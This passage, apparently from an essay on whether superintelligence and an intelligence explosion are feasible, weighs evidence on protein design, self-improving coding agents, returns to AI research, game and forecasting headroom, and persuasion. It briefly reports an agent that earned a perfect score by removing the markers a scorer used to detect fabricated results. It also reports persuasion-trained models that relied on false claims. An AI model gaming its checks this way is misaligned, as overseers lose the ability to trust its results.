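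AlphaFold compares a protein with related ones from other species, and it worked less well on proteins with few known relatives. It therefore also depends on a record of the proteins evolution has produced, and designers of diamond machine parts have no comparable record.

A thinker could in principle do without examples and calculate from physics. In 2011 researchers at D. E. Shaw Research used a purpose-built supercomputer to simulate, atom by atom, how twelve small proteins fold. The simulated chains folded into roughly the right shapes, but the longest had only 80 amino acids, and many human proteins have several hundred. The researchers had also adjusted their formulas for the forces between atoms to fit laboratory measurements, so their method still relied on earlier experiments.

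Designing a new protein is a harder test than predicting a natural one, because a new protein has not already worked in nature. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, a task usually done by specialised biology models. Specialised models still helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates. In laboratory tests, proteins based on the designs showed evidence of binding across five targets. About 11% of the designs bound their targets, according to *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026), a UA.News summary of a news report in *Nature*.

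For More's side, the important number is the 89% that failed. The models could not tell which of their designs would work, so somebody had to make the proteins and test them. But for many purposes one success is enough. If each design has an independent 11% chance of binding, the chance of at least one success among n designs is:

1 − 0.89ⁿ

The chance that at least one design works is about 90% with 20 designs and about 99% with 40. A laboratory can test 40 designs at the same time, so most failures add expense but no extra weeks. In practice the chances are not independent, because some targets are much harder than others and a wrong assumption can spoil every design for a given target.

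The 11% success rate looks much worse for a machine with many parts. If a device needs 20 new proteins and each has an 11% chance of working, all 20 will work about once in 15 billion billion attempts. At 99% each, all 20 would work about 82% of the time. Engineers would normally avoid this problem by testing each part before assembly, but that takes an extra round of experiments, and Yudkowsky's one-week timetable allows only two. Binding to a target is also simpler than working as part of a machine that follows instructions. An 11% success rate is therefore far too low for his timetable, though OpenAI's models are not superintelligent.

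### Fewer experiments, and many at once

A superintelligence could choose its experiments better than people do. Suppose one of a million equally likely explanations is true, and each experiment gives a yes or a no. The most informative experiment would rule out half of the remaining explanations, so finding the right one would take about 20 experiments (log₂ 1,000,000). A less skilled researcher whose experiments each ruled out a tenth of those remaining would need about 130. If each experiment took two weeks and they had to be run one at a time, the superintelligence would finish in 40 weeks and the less skilled researcher in five years.

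No amount of intelligence would reduce the 20 much further, because each yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information. But many experiments give more than a yes or a no. One X-ray measurement of a protein crystal can locate thousands of atoms. The superintelligence might also find that existing data already rule out most of the million explanations. And if it could choose all 20 experiments in advance, it could run them at the same time and finish in two weeks.

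The time a project takes therefore depends less on how many experiments it needs than on how many have to wait for the results of earlier ones. A better thinker could probably shorten that sequence a great deal by preparing for several possible results or testing many designs at once. It would need enough laboratories and materials, and it could not plan an experiment around an undiscovered phenomenon.

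Some experiments would be slow even if no others were needed. Directly testing whether a drug prevents dementia twenty years later takes twenty years. A superintelligence might find an early sign of the disease in blood and check within months whether the drug changes it. It could look for that sign using the UK Biobank, which has stored blood from half a million people for well over a decade and follows their health.

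Doctors have been misled by this kind of shortcut before. In the 1980s they gave many heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, which were a known warning sign. A trial then found that two of the drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats but raised the death rate. A superintelligence might have understood the heart well enough to foresee this, but before the trial, doctors would have had little reason to believe it over the cardiologists who were confident the drugs saved lives.

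## Does self-improvement speed up or slow down?

Slow experiments hold back AI research less than medicine, because most AI experiments run on computers and finish within hours or weeks. If machines can greatly speed up any field, it is probably AI research. But Good's intelligence explosion also requires each improvement to make the next one come sooner.

### Good's argument and Hanson's objection

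Good's argument has three steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
2. Those machines would be better designers still, and could design machines better than themselves.
3. Intelligence would therefore explode and leave people far behind.

A machine that designs machines better than people do may still be unable to design one better than itself. Even if every machine improves on the last, the gains may shrink. Suppose the first machine is 1.5 times as able as a person, the second 1.75 times, the third 1.875 times, and so on, with each gain half the size of the one before. The machines keep improving, but none becomes twice as able as a person.

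Hanson objected along these lines in his 1998 comment on Vinge. Designers usually make the easiest improvements first, so the ones left for a better machine are harder. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already made and can't repeat: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

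### Both forces in one equation

Good was right that better machines do more research, and Hanson was right that the remaining research gets harder. A simple model includes both effects:

growth rate of A = c × A^(a − b)

A is the system's ability, most easily pictured as its software's efficiency, and c sets the starting pace. The number a measures how much more research a better system does, and b measures how fast improvements get harder. When A doubles, the system does 2^a times as much research, but the next 1% improvement takes 2^b times as much. For example, a is 1 if software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, and they do twice as much research.

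Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.5. After one doubling the system does twice as much research, while the next doubling needs 2^0.5, or 1.41 times as much. It therefore takes 1.41/2, or about 0.71, of the time. If the first doubling took a year, the total time for all the doublings would be:

1 + 0.71 + 0.50 + 0.35 + … ≈ 3.4 years

Now suppose b is 2. The second doubling needs four times as much research as the first, but the system does research only twice as fast, so the second doubling takes two years and the third takes four.

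| a | b | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 8.5 months | 16 days | 3.3 years |
| 1 | 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1 | 2 | 2 years | 512 years | 1,023 years |

Improvements get harder in every row, including the one where progress accelerates. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) also makes the point that progress can speed up in calendar time while each step takes more work. Hanson's observation is therefore not enough to refute Good unless he also shows that b is larger than a.

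No real system could complete an infinite number of doublings in 3.4 years. Forethought allows for twelve factors of ten in software, or about 40 doublings. In the first row, the fortieth doubling would take 43 seconds. Training a large model takes weeks or months, so training time, which the equation leaves out, would start to limit progress long before the fortieth doubling.

The numbers a and b could also change over time. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, compares the strength of the feedback with the rise in difficulty and calls the result a reproduction number, a term borrowed from epidemiology. Small improvements compound from one development cycle to the next when this number is above 1 and fade when it is below 1. Rising difficulty can push the number back below 1 after a period of acceleration. In Burtsev's model, companies that share their improvements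 can pass 1 together even if none would alone.

In this model, fast progress is also poor evidence of an explosion. More productive researchers speed up progress without changing the reproduction number, and that number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration.

### Estimates of the balance

Researchers often combine the two numbers into "returns to research effort", or r, which in this model is a divided by b. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that each 1% increase in the total research done so far raises the growth rate by r − 1 percent. If r is 1.2, the growth rate would rise by 0.2%.

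The best-known data on b come from computer chips. In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues reported that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. The number of transistors grew by about 35% a year, while research became about 6.8% less productive each year. Dividing 6.8 by 35 gives a b of about 0.2. Bloom and his colleagues estimated b at about 3 for the American economy as a whole. If a were 1 in both cases, r would be 5 for chips and a third for the economy.

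Estimates for software fall between these extremes. Epoch AI researchers put r at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for image recognition. Forethought's 2025 estimate for AI software as a whole runs from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. If a is 1, each doubling would take 0.89 times as long as the previous one at the middle value, 0.61 times as long at the top of the range, and 2.8 times as long at the bottom.

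*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) says the evidence suggests that diminishing returns would not prevent an explosion, but notes that this finding rests on limited data and simplified models. It describes the evidence on whether a shortage of computing power would prevent one as mixed.

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks such evidence is much too weak. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, he argues that sustained acceleration is an extraordinary claim and that its supporters have not given the strong evidence it needs. He points out that good ideas become harder to find, citing the chip data as an example. He also argues that performance usually grows much more slowly than the resources used to improve it. Chess programs, for instance, have needed exponentially more computing power to gain rating points at a steady rate.

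The chip data support Thorstad less than they seem to, because transistor counts grew by a factor of millions while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, which makes b only 0.2. His point about performance is harder to answer, because it concerns what A measures. If A is the number of copies a computer can run, A could explode while the system's skill at any particular task rose only steadily. He is also right about the burden of proof, since Forethought's range includes both acceleration and a rapid fade.

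### Programs that rewrite themselves

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a design for a self-improving program, which he called a Gödel machine. It runs an ordinary problem-solving program alongside a second program that searches for proofs. The proofs start from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its code, its goal and what it knows about its surroundings. The machine changes its code when it finds a proof that the change would serve its goal better than leaving the code alone and searching further. It can rewrite any part of itself, including the proof search.

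Nobody has built a practical Gödel machine, because hardly any useful change can be proved beneficial in advance. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of adding a testing tool to a program that writes code. The tool could help, but if it was designed for a different setup, it might make the program perform worse, and the only realistic way to find out is to try it.

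Their Darwin Gödel Machine therefore replaces proof with testing. It starts with one simple coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and edit code, and then repeats four steps:

1. It chooses a parent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent studies records of its own performance, proposes a new feature and writes the feature into a copy of its own code.
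3. The new version attempts 10 programming tasks and, if it does well enough, 50 more.
4. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best version solved 50% of the problems on SWE-bench, up from 20%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The program had added more precise editing tools and a step in which a language model picks the best of several attempts at a problem. When the researchers made the original agent write all the changes, the gains tapered off quickly, so the improved versions seem to have been better at making further improvements. The archive also mattered, since two ancestors of the best version scored lower than their parents.

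The program never changed its underlying language model, only the code around it. Its changes to that code were still useful with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model than the one used in the experiment, the original agent solved 19% of the problems and the evolved agent solved 59.5%.

In *Group-Evolving Agents*, Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) let several agents share what they had learned instead of keeping each family line separate. Their system reached 71.0% on SWE-bench, against 56.7% for a version of the 2025 design that produced a similar number of agents. Both systems switched to a better language model for the last third of their rounds, so the comparison is fair. But Anthropic built that model, so not all of the rise from 20% to 71% came from self-improvement.

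In the 2025 design, people also wrote the procedure that turned test results into instructions for the next change, and the program could not edit it. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made this procedure editable. The program then created a record of past scores and a memory for lessons from earlier versions. To test whether it had become better at making improvements, the researchers applied procedures it had developed on two tasks, reviewing papers and training simulated robots, to a third, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. In 50 rounds these procedures raised the grading score from 0 to 0.63, while the original procedure typically produced no gain.

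A longer test weakened this apparently strong evidence for Good's argument. When the original program could rewrite its own procedure for 200 rounds, it reached 0.61, compared with 0.64 for the program with the head start, and the difference was not statistically significant. Earlier self-improvement had saved time but did not clearly lead to a better result. Zhang and colleagues say that their experiments do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

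*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) compares an evolved agent with its human-designed ancestor more directly, in what it calls an ignition test. Each agent ran a self-improvement process three times, for 50 steps each time. The ancestor's runs ended with slightly better performance on average, but three runs per agent were too few to show which was better at self-improvement. *CoEvoBench* (2026) reports that the first new version usually accounts for most of the gain, and that improving an already improved system adds comparatively little.

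These results fit Hanson's objection. A program that can edit only the code around a fixed language model soon runs out of easy changes. The results are weaker evidence about a system that could train a better model, which none of these programs did. Several successful rounds of self-improvement would not settle the question in Good's favour. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) points out that a larger gain in one generation need not shorten the next, and that checking each change may require more resources over time.

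### Trusting a more capable successor

A program about to replace itself with a more capable version faces the same problem as the human designers of a superintelligence. It can't predict everything its successor will do, so it needs some general reason to trust the successor's decisions.

Proof seems to offer one. Suppose the successor acts only when it has proved that an action is good. The older program wouldn't have to foresee the actions if it could prove that whatever the successor proves is true. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff explained in 2013 why this fails when both programs reason from the same axioms:

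1. The older program has to prove that every statement provable from the axioms is true.
2. This includes the claim "if the axioms prove that 1 = 2, then 1 = 2".
3. Since 1 does not equal 2, the claim can hold only if the axioms never prove that 1 = 2, which means that they are consistent.
4. Gödel showed that consistent axioms strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove their own consistency.
5. The older program therefore cannot give the proof it needs.

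A theorem Martin Löb published in 1955 extends this from "1 = 2" to every statement. Such a system can prove "if I can prove this, it is true" only for statements it can already prove. The older program would have to prove for itself that each of the successor's actions was good, and it built a more capable successor partly to avoid that work.

A system that must prove its successor's reasoning reliable could approve one that reasons from weaker axioms, because strong axioms can prove that some weaker ones are reliable. But that successor would in turn need a still weaker one, so each generation would lose reasoning power. Researchers have proposed partial ways around this problem, including systems that assign probabilities to mathematical statements instead of requiring certainty.

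The obstacle affects only a machine that requires this kind of proof. People trust arithmetic without having proved it consistent from within, and the Darwin Gödel Machine accepts new versions of itself based on their test scores. But test scores are no guarantee, and a test can miss what matters. Sakana AI, which helped develop the program, described an experiment in which agents earned points for not making up the results of tools they had never used. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect made-up results.

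Even an accurate score may measure the wrong thing, because the version that solves the most problems may not produce the best descendants. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a program called the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which tries to solve this by judging each version by its whole line of descendants. Tests can also become too easy. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems went from low single-digit scores on SWE-bench to nearly full marks in two years.

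### AI systems doing AI research

A laboratory can also improve AI systems by having them do more of the research, without any program editing itself. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in two parts in September and November, measures how much of this work the company's agents do. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises the main November figures. In October the agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

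In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

These percentages cover only the tasks researchers chose to hand over. The mix of tasks changed between March and October, so part of the rise may come from people learning what to delegate. The figures also leave out the choice of what to work on. In September OpenAI said that people still set its research priorities and judged which ideas to pursue, and that high-level planning was a minimal part of its agents' output. Researchers interviewed for the November report credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

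Anthropic found a similar gap in June 2026. It gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. But the company said Claude was still far behind people at choosing goals. This may not last, because Claude models seem to be getting better at choosing what to do next in research. Anthropic studied 129 moments when a researcher had made a wrong choice, and another Claude model judged that Mythos Preview had suggested a better next step in 64% of them, compared with 51% for a model from five months earlier.

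A success rate also doesn't measure how much faster AI itself is improving. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and ten times as many ideas are of limited use if the computers can test only twice as many. OpenAI says computing power may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink. Its researchers ran more experiments in 2026, but they also had many more computers to run them on.

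People disagree widely about how much AI progress speeds up when researchers work faster. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that progress would double if researchers worked about five times faster. It also quotes an Anthropic estimate that doubling progress would require a productivity gain about ten times what the company observes, which Redwood Research interprets as roughly 40 times.

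This disagreement matters for the growth model. If progress rises as a fixed power of the speed of work, with computing power unchanged, a fivefold speed-up that doubles progress implies:

a = log 2 / log 5 ≈ 0.43

With a 40-fold speed-up, a would be about 0.19. This value and the earlier one are both far below the 1 used in the examples. If b were 0.2, as for chips, the earlier value would still produce acceleration, while 0.19 would leave growth almost steady. If b were 0.83, which gives Forethought's middle value of r when a is 1, progress would slow down with either value of a. Estimates of r from past software improvements may also be too high for this purpose, because computing power was growing quickly while researchers made those improvements.

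The most direct measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Rundown AI, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The estimate of 1.9 falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached its conclusions.

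A similar jump happened before agents did much of the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. A single new method can therefore nearly double the pace without any feedback loop. Researchers would need to see several doublings, each faster than the last and without a matching rise in computing power, to distinguish Good's intelligence explosion from a series of new methods.

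## How far above the best humans can performance go?

Faster improvement matters only on tasks with headroom, which is the gap between the best human performance and the best possible performance. Noughts and crosses has none, because any careful adult already plays it perfectly. Nobody knows how much headroom there is in most of the things people want from a superintelligence.

### Draughts, Go and chess

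In draughts, the best human play left very little room for improvement. In 2007 the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues finished a calculation they had begun in 1989, and proved that the game is a draw if neither player makes a mistake. A perfect player would therefore never lose, but Marion Tinsley, the strongest human player, had lost only about seven serious games in 45 years, two of them to Schaeffer's program.

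Go had far more room above the best humans. AlphaGo's successor, announced 19 months after the match with Lee Sedol, won all 100 of its games against the version that had beaten him. Some professionals used to guess that a perfect player could give them a head start of about three stones and still have an even game. In January 2018 the program Fine Art gave two stones to Ke Jie, one of the best players in the world, and won. Programs have improved since then, and KataGo's defeats show that even the strongest are far from perfect, so the guess of three stones was probably too low.

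Chess is harder to judge, because the top engines usually draw with each other from the normal starting position. But they still make mistakes. A chess column in The Spectator Australia describes a position that the engine Stockfish rated as an almost certain win for White, although its opponent, Leela Chess Zero, had already found a way to avoid losing.

### Giving the human an extra piece

Handicap games give a better measurement. The engine starts without one or more of its pieces, which shows how large a head start a human needs to make the game even.

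Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine based on the ideas behind DeepMind's AlphaZero, and volunteers have trained versions of it to play without a knight, a rook or a queen. The project's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) recounts the first attempts. In March 2024, an ordinary network playing without a knight lost to the grandmaster David Navara. Nine months later, a network trained for the handicap beat Awonder Liang, who had almost the same rating as Navara. The trained network also easily beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman in somewhat slower games, according to the project's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024).

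Most later results come from Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the programs on two home computers. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast-chess players, lost 14–2 with an extra knight and 9.5–4.5 with an extra rook. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) covers 31 slow games in which the humans had an extra rook and could win prize money. In the table, "3 min + 2 s" means three minutes for the whole game plus two seconds for each move.

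| Leela plays without | Human opponents | Human's time | Leela's wins–draws–losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Navara (ordinary network) | mostly 3 min + 2 s | 2–2–6 |
| Knight | Liang | fast games | 6–7–1 |
| Knight | Lenderman | 15 min + 10 s | 14–2–2 |
| Knight | Joel Benjamin, rated 2,473 | 60 min + 30 s | 1–5–2 |
| Rook | Nakamura | 3 min + 2 s | 7–5–2 |
| Rook | Top-50 grandmasters, average 2,714 | mostly 3 min + 2 s | 39–11–9 |
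| Rook | Jerusalem players, average 2,166 | 90 min + 30 s | 18–8–5 |
| Queen | Online players rated over 3,000 at one-minute chess | 1 min | 338–50–58 |

Humans do much better against Leela when they have more time. Benjamin, a former American champion, won his match in January 2025 with an extra knight and an hour per game. A day later Fabiano Caruana, then second in the world rankings, lost 8.5–0.5 with the same extra knight but only three minutes per game. When Leela played without a rook, it performed like a player rated 2,909 if the humans had three minutes, but only 2,321 if they had ninety. Leela moved within a second or two in all these games. From the Jerusalem games, Kaufman estimates that a slow game would be even for an international master (rated about 2,400) with an extra rook, or a strong grandmaster (about 2,600) with an extra knight.

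In early 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong player to beat Leela over 30 fast games in which Leela started without its queen and the human started without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several grandmasters failed and only Jeffery Xiong succeeded, by 20 points to 14. Kaufman expects Leela's results to get noticeably worse with every minute added to the clock.

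These matches show that skill can make up for a shortage of resources, at least against an opponent with little time to think. But the shortage is smaller than it sounds. Each side normally starts with 39 points, counting a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. Leela therefore has 87% of its opponent's points when it starts without a rook, and 77% without a queen. A player who started with only a king could not win, however skilled, because a lone king cannot give checkmate.

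The results also depend on human mistakes. *Search-contempt* (2025), a paper on the search method behind these programs, found that searching more positions helped Leela only up to a point, about 800 positions per move when it played without a queen. Beyond that, it began to play like an ordinary engine and played worse. An ordinary engine chooses moves on the assumption that the opponent will reply well, but a side without its queen loses to good replies whatever it plays. To win, Leela has to pick moves that people tend to answer badly. In Jerusalem, nobody who scored below 97% on the chess site's measure of accuracy beat Leela when it played without a rook, and some players lost with scores above 90%.

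Kaufman disagrees that this is only trickery. The programs avoid even exchanges, which he argues is right against any opponent, because being behind 9 to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4.

A weaker player can also steer the game into positions where skill matters little. A forum member rated about 2,080 on the chess site Lichess drew five of 14 fast games against the chess engine Leela when it started without a rook. In the games he posted, he locked the pawns together and shuffled his pieces until the position repeated. Another player used an old opening to beat the version that starts without a knight, as described in *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy*.

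Uri Blass (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, points out that one-minute chess is nearly a different game, in which moving the mouse quickly matters. The fast results are therefore a poor guide to conflicts that last for months. The rules also barred the humans from using a chess engine. Anyone with an extra rook and a phone running Stockfish should beat Leela comfortably. People facing a superintelligence might likewise get help from other AI systems, if they had any they could trust.

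### Forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI can far outplay people at chess, but they think few important tasks are like chess. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they say trained people are already close to the limit in forecasting and persuasion. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

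Their argument about forecasting is easiest to see with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a forecast and what happened (1 if the event occurs, 0 if it doesn't). Lower is better. If an event has a true chance p, given everything a forecaster could know, and the forecaster says q, then:

expected score = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, given the available evidence. A forecaster who says 60% can expect a Brier score of 0.22, where lower is better, and one who says 70% can expect 0.21. Judging the same evidence perfectly improves the expected score by only 0.01, because nearly all the error comes from chance. A superintelligence that found overlooked evidence and raised the chance to 95% could expect a score of about 0.05. How far it could outperform people therefore depends on how much useful evidence they miss, and chaos makes some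 of the remaining error impossible for any forecaster to remove.

Forecasting skill has no absolute scale. As Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out, a perfect record of predicting whether the sun will rise is unimpressive, so the only useful test is to compare forecasters on the same questions. Two organisations regularly do this with AI systems and people.

The forecasting site Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. A score of 0 means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The AI team scored −17.7 and −20.0 in the first two quarters of 2025, then −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports −0.26 for the summer, a difference far too small to show that either team was better. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual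 AI system. A team of all 274 AI systems did worse than the team of ten, scoring −12.08.

The other comparison is ForecastBench, which tests AI systems against superforecasters, people with outstanding records of prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, found several systems statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. One system ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. However, the superforecasters last answered questions in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would do now. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that a system compared with superforecasters' two-year-old results has not caught up with them. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in superforecasting, but the institute lists the same weakness.

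Some earlier claims of parity were weaker still. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's work, says researchers often tested systems on questions whose answers were already known, so search results could reveal the answers. The Metaculus comparisons avoid this by asking about the future. In 2025, Robert de Neufville wrote that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says they are now close, and notes that in August AI systems held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament, including first.

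Market prices are a harder standard, since they combine what many people know. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, examined 527 AI and human entrants on ForecastBench and found none that had clearly beaten the market price it was given. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that did worse than the market, but averaging its forecasts with the market's gave better results than the market alone. The system must have picked up something the traders had missed, so it was possible to forecast more accurately than the market price.

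Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, but there is little evidence for a ceiling. Chess engines also matched the best humans before surpassing them. AI systems have matched professional forecasters for only two seasons, which is too short to tell whether they will stay at that level.

Forecasting scientific advances may be a different skill from scientific reasoning. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) built questions from 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. GPT-5.4 was the best of the six models at picking the method behind an advance from four options. It was right 79% of the time, against 25% for guessing. When asked whether an advance would happen by a given date, it was right 49% of the time, while answering "no" every time would have scored 57%.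 Its predicted dates were on average nine and a half months too late.

Another result in the same study makes this apparently severe limit hard to interpret. GPT-5.4 did almost as badly, at about 50%, on advances published before its training data ended, so difficulty with prediction can't be its only problem. Many of the questions concerned very specific findings, such as whether a certain kind of opioid drug would strengthen pain relief in mice without affecting their breathing, and the false versions differed only in details. The scores are measured against guessing, so we also can't tell from them how much better a human scientist would do. GPT-5.4 was no longer among the strongest models by late 2026.

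### Persuasion

In persuasion experiments, AI has done somewhat better than ordinary people. In 2025 Francesco Salvi and colleagues reported on 900 people who debated online with either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic personal details about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, it was more persuasive than a human debater 64% of the time, excluding ties. Without those details it did about as well as people.

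Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues had volunteers take a quiz while a persuader tried to steer them towards a right or wrong answer. Human persuaders earned a bonus if they succeeded. The volunteers chose the suggested answer about 60% of the time when the persuader was a person and about 68% of the time when it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024.

In the largest study of what makes a model persuasive, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had almost 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 models. They measured how far each conversation moved a person's agreement with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100. Using ten times as much computation to train a model added only about 1.6 points. If that rate continued, a millionfold increase would add fewer than ten points. Training a model specifically to persuade helped more. The most persuasive version moved people by about 16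 points, mainly by including many factual claims in its messages, and many of those claims were false.

None of this settles how far AI could surpass the best humans at persuasion. The people in the first two studies were ordinary participants, not the best salespeople or trial lawyers, so beating them doesn't establish that AI is above the best humans. Changing an answer in a quiz is also much easier than getting somebody to hand over their savings, which is closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. But a machine could have great influence even if it were no more persuasive than the best humans in a single conversation, because a company can run millions of conversations at once, while a human persuader can talk to perhaps a few dozen people a day.

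### The limits of a brain

A more general argument for large headroom is that the human brain has physical limits that an engineer building a mind would not have to accept. It weighs about 1.4 kilograms, runs on about 20 watts, and has to be small enough at birth to fit through the birth canal. Its signals travel at up to roughly 120 metres per second, about two and a half million times slower than light. Neurons fire so slowly that a conclusion someone reaches in one second can't depend on a chain of more than about a hundred firings, while a processor could take a billion steps in that time.

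In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky argues that human brains evolved to hunt deer and argue over the meat, not to do science. He compares Einstein's achievement to building the fastest car ever made entirely of jelly, and notes that a person needs full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers. He calculates that if an important insight takes five minutes, someone who worked every waking hour could have 5,760 of them in a month, far more than anyone does.

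The last figure assumes that an insight never has to wait for an experiment or new data, so we can infer little from it about how fast science could go. Arithmetic is a better example. Even the fastest people who multiply using tricks are millions of times slower than a cheap computer. Machines have already made most of the possible improvement over human arithmetic, which changed the world a great deal, but by far less than a factor of a million.

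The limits of the brain show that much better thinkers are physically possible, but they don't show that better thinking would help with every task. They suggest that a machine should gain most on tasks that require long chains of exact steps or holding a lot of information in mind at once, as chess does. It should gain least where evidence is scarce and everyone has already seen it, as with many questions about next year's election.

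### Where Einstein belongs on the scale

Yudkowsky often draws intelligence as a line, with a mouse near the left end, then a chimpanzee, then the "village idiot" and Einstein at almost the same point. The line continues far to the right, towards planet-sized computers. He argues that all humans have the same brain parts with minor adjustments, and that a chimpanzee couldn't tell Einstein from anyone else. If he is right, a machine that reached the level of an ordinary person would need only a little more improvement to pass Einstein, and there would be no reason for the improvement to stop there.

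When Yudkowsky showed this diagram at a conference in 2006, Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, told him that it looked wrong and that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky attributed the disagreement to culture, since he had read about planet-sized brains in science fiction at the age of twelve. His reading explains why he found the diagram natural, but it isn't evidence that the diagram is right.

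Readers raised better objections in the comments on Overcoming Bias, the blog where the essay first appeared. One noted that a mouse also has a cerebellum and a hippocampus, so by the argument from brain parts it belongs next to Einstein too. Another said that everyone could agree on the order of the points but nobody had defined the distances, so Einstein might be 20% cleverer than the reader or ten times cleverer, depending on the scale. Several doubted that intelligence is a single quantity. Someone proposed the "sentience quotient", which puts humans at about 13 and allows machines to reach 50. But it also gives a simple superconducting switch, which isn't clever, a score of 23, and another commenter replied that it measures only how efficiently a thing processes information.

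Anna Salamon, another commenter, distinguished how much design work it takes to produce a mind from how much that mind can accomplish, two scales that the diagram combines. The step from chimpanzee to human clearly took much more design work than any difference between people, because evolution took far longer to produce it. But the gap between what Einstein and an ordinary person can accomplish might be very large. Yudkowsky accepted the distinction but doubted that the two scales would differ much. He argued that if a virus killed enough clever people to lower average intelligence by one standard deviation, the next generation would still have physicists, because society would pick out its brightest children and train them. This is plausible, but they might be worse physicists, and Salamon's second scale would measure the difference in what they could accomplish.

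Chess ratings put numbers on that scale, and they support Hofstadter. A casual player might be rated 1,000 and the best human about 2,850, while the best engines are rated roughly 3,600 on their own lists. The range among humans is more than twice the gap between the best human and the engines. Programs also took a long time to cross the human range. In 1967 Mac Hack played in tournaments at the level of a modest club player, and Deep Blue didn't beat Kasparov until thirty years later.

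The ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games fit Yudkowsky's picture better. AI systems went from solving almost none of them in March 2026 to needing fewer moves than the median person by September. How much people differ in ability seems to depend on the task, and so does the time a machine takes to go from matching an ordinary person to overtaking the best.

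## Can people judge work they could not have done?

A machine that was better than the best humans at some task would produce work no person could have done. If people could still tell whether the work was right, they would learn something about what the machine can do. Sometimes checking the work is easy, even for someone with no talent for the task.

### Checking against finding

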